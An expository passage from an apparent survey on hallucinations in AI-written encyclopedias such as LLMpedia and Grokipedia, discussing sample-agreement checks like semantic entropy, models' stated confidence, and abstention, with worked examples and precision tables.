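Readers don't seem to notice such errors unconsciously either. *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026) recorded the brain activity of 27 people as they read text written by a model. Their brains responded differently to hallucinated words than to other words only when they correctly identified the hallucination.

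### Two ways researchers could be misled

Resemblance to Wikipedia is a risky quick check of an AI-written encyclopedia. In comparing LLMpedia and Grokipedia on heavily edited subjects, Saeed and Razniewski also measured how much vocabulary each shared with Wikipedia. Their measure gives more weight to rarer words and runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). Grokipedia's articles averaged 0.493 and LLMpedia's 0.256, but a smaller share of Grokipedia's claims were supported, and more were refuted when checked against Wikipedia (1.8% against 0.8%).

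Mixed-up identities, like those in Chiang and Lee's biographies, can produce this result. One Grokipedia article combined three men called Martin Schmidt. But the comparison doesn't show that staying close to Wikipedia makes an article less accurate, because the two encyclopedias differ in many other ways. LLMpedia's developers also ran the check themselves, and the gap in supported claims was only 2.9 points when other websites were used as evidence.

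Asking a model to summarize its own knowledge can also mislead readers. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* compares ChatGPT's answers to three questions about what it knows with the triples in GPTKB v1.5. ChatGPT first denied knowing any individual people, then suggested that it knows millions to billions. GPTKB contains 1.2 million. ChatGPT also said it probably knows more men than women and more about Chinese entities than Canadian ones, but GPTKB contains more women than men and 3.29 Canadian entities for every Chinese one.

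ChatGPT could not count the entities in its weights. It based its answers on what public sources probably contain, for example that China is more widely documented, but they read like a report on its own memory. The audit calls both comparative answers false, which is too strong. GPT-4.1 usually left out people's gender, so men may be the majority. The crawl also used English prompts and started from an American engineer, which would favour Canada. ChatGPT's answers may therefore happen to be right, but they are not evidence either way.

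### What agreement between samples can detect

Checking claims against outside evidence is the most direct remedy, but there is often none for obscure subjects. Several methods instead use only the model's own output. In 2023, Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced SelfCheckGPT, which has a model write about the same subject several times and checks each sentence of the first text against the others. The texts should agree on where someone was born if the model has learned it, and give different places otherwise.

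Farquhar and colleagues (2024) developed a related measure called semantic entropy. A program asks the same question many times and groups answers that mean the same, so "Paris" and "the city of Paris" count as one. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

It is 0 when all answers agree and rises as they spread out. For a biography, the program first splits the text into claims and writes questions that each claim would answer.

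These methods detect guesses, which are only one kind of error. Suppose a researcher asks a model three questions, ten times each, and flags any answer with an entropy above 0.5:

| Question | Ten answers | Entropy | Flagged? | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Vannevar Bush born? | Everett ×10 | 0 | No | Right |
| When was a certain village schoolteacher born? | 1871 ×4, 1874 ×3, 1869 ×2, 1880 ×1 | 1.28 | Yes | Probably wrong |
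| Who coined the word "hypertext"? | Vannevar Bush ×9, Ted Nelson ×1 | 0.33 | No | Wrong |

The method correctly flags the schoolteacher's birth year, but it accepts the claim that Bush coined the word "hypertext", although Ted Nelson did. This error could come from the many texts that mention Bush and hypertext together. Asking the model a hundred times would not help, because every answer comes from the same weights. Keeping only the most common answer would discard the one correct reply. Another model might not help either, if it was trained on the same texts.

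Checking whether a model's answers agree has had moderate results in practice. In a comparison by Obeso and colleagues, semantic entropy did clearly worse on long texts than a probe with access to the model's internal states. Readers may also overrate agreement. In a preliminary study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, some participants became more confident because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times.

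### Can a model state its own confidence?

Explanations could also state the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues prepared explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people trusted the answers more when the wording was more confident. When the researchers kept only the judgements in which the wording matched the probability the model had given its answer, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They did not choose more right answers themselves, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply a better one.

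By contrast, Denecke and Gabarron found that tone hardly mattered. Participants judged the chatbot confident however it phrased its advice, so readers may need an explicit statement of doubt.

The wording has to be based on a reliable measure of confidence, and the confidence a model states when asked is often unreliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that the confidence models assigned to their answers was largely unrelated to whether the answers were right. Confidence also depended on who had supplied the answer. For some wrong answers, it was close to 0 when the answer came from the user but as high as 60% when it came from the model. So a researcher who wants a model to check a biography it wrote should probably present the claims as someone else's.

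People judge their own accuracy better than language models do, at least on simple questions. In an experiment in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered 66% of yes-or-no questions correctly and thought they had got 70% right. Language models of similar accuracy overestimated their accuracy by far more.

### Leaving out doubtful facts

Once a program can measure how doubtful a claim is, the model can abstain from claims that score badly. It can answer "I don't know" in an interview, as the worked examples in LMCRAWL's prompts encouraged GPT-3 to do, or leave the claim out of an article.

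Abstention usually removes some true statements along with the false ones. Suppose an article has 100 claims, of which 70 are true, and a filter removes every claim that changes from sample to sample. If 63 of the true claims and 6 of the false ones are stable, 69 claims remain and 91% of them are true. The seven true claims that were removed are likely to be the obscure ones that made open-ended elicitation worthwhile. The six remaining errors are harder to spot because the text around them is more reliable.

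LLMpedia's developers tested two versions of this idea with GPT-5-mini before the main run. One was the fact sheet of high-confidence facts that the model wrote before the article. The other was a prompt that required a confidence score for every linked entity. Saeed and Razniewski tried each combination with two amounts of reasoning, and checked 500 articles for each of the eight settings. The table gives precision, which again leaves out unverifiable claims:

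| | Minimal reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 94.7% | 90.7% |
| Confidence scores | 94.5% | 92.1% |
| Fact sheet | 96.2% | 93.9% |
| Both | 96.3% | 95.3% |

The fact sheet raised precision in every comparison. The confidence scores made almost no difference with minimal reasoning, which is unsurprising because the program used them to choose the subjects of later articles, not to remove claims.

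More reasoning lowered precision in all four rows. With the standard prompt, the share of refuted claims rose from 4.5% to 8.2%. Calderon and colleagues found that models recalled many more facts when they could reason first, but those models were answering direct questions. Such a question has one answer, which reasoning can help the model find. An article has no fixed list of facts, so a model that reasons longer can also produce more speculative details to include. The fact sheet reduced the loss of precision, perhaps because the model was already committed to a list.

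Saeed and Razniewski left the fact sheet out of the main run because it would have cost about $850 more per million articles. GPT-5-mini therefore wrote LLMpedia's million articles from the standard prompt, and it could probably have written a somewhat more accurate encyclopedia with the fact sheet.
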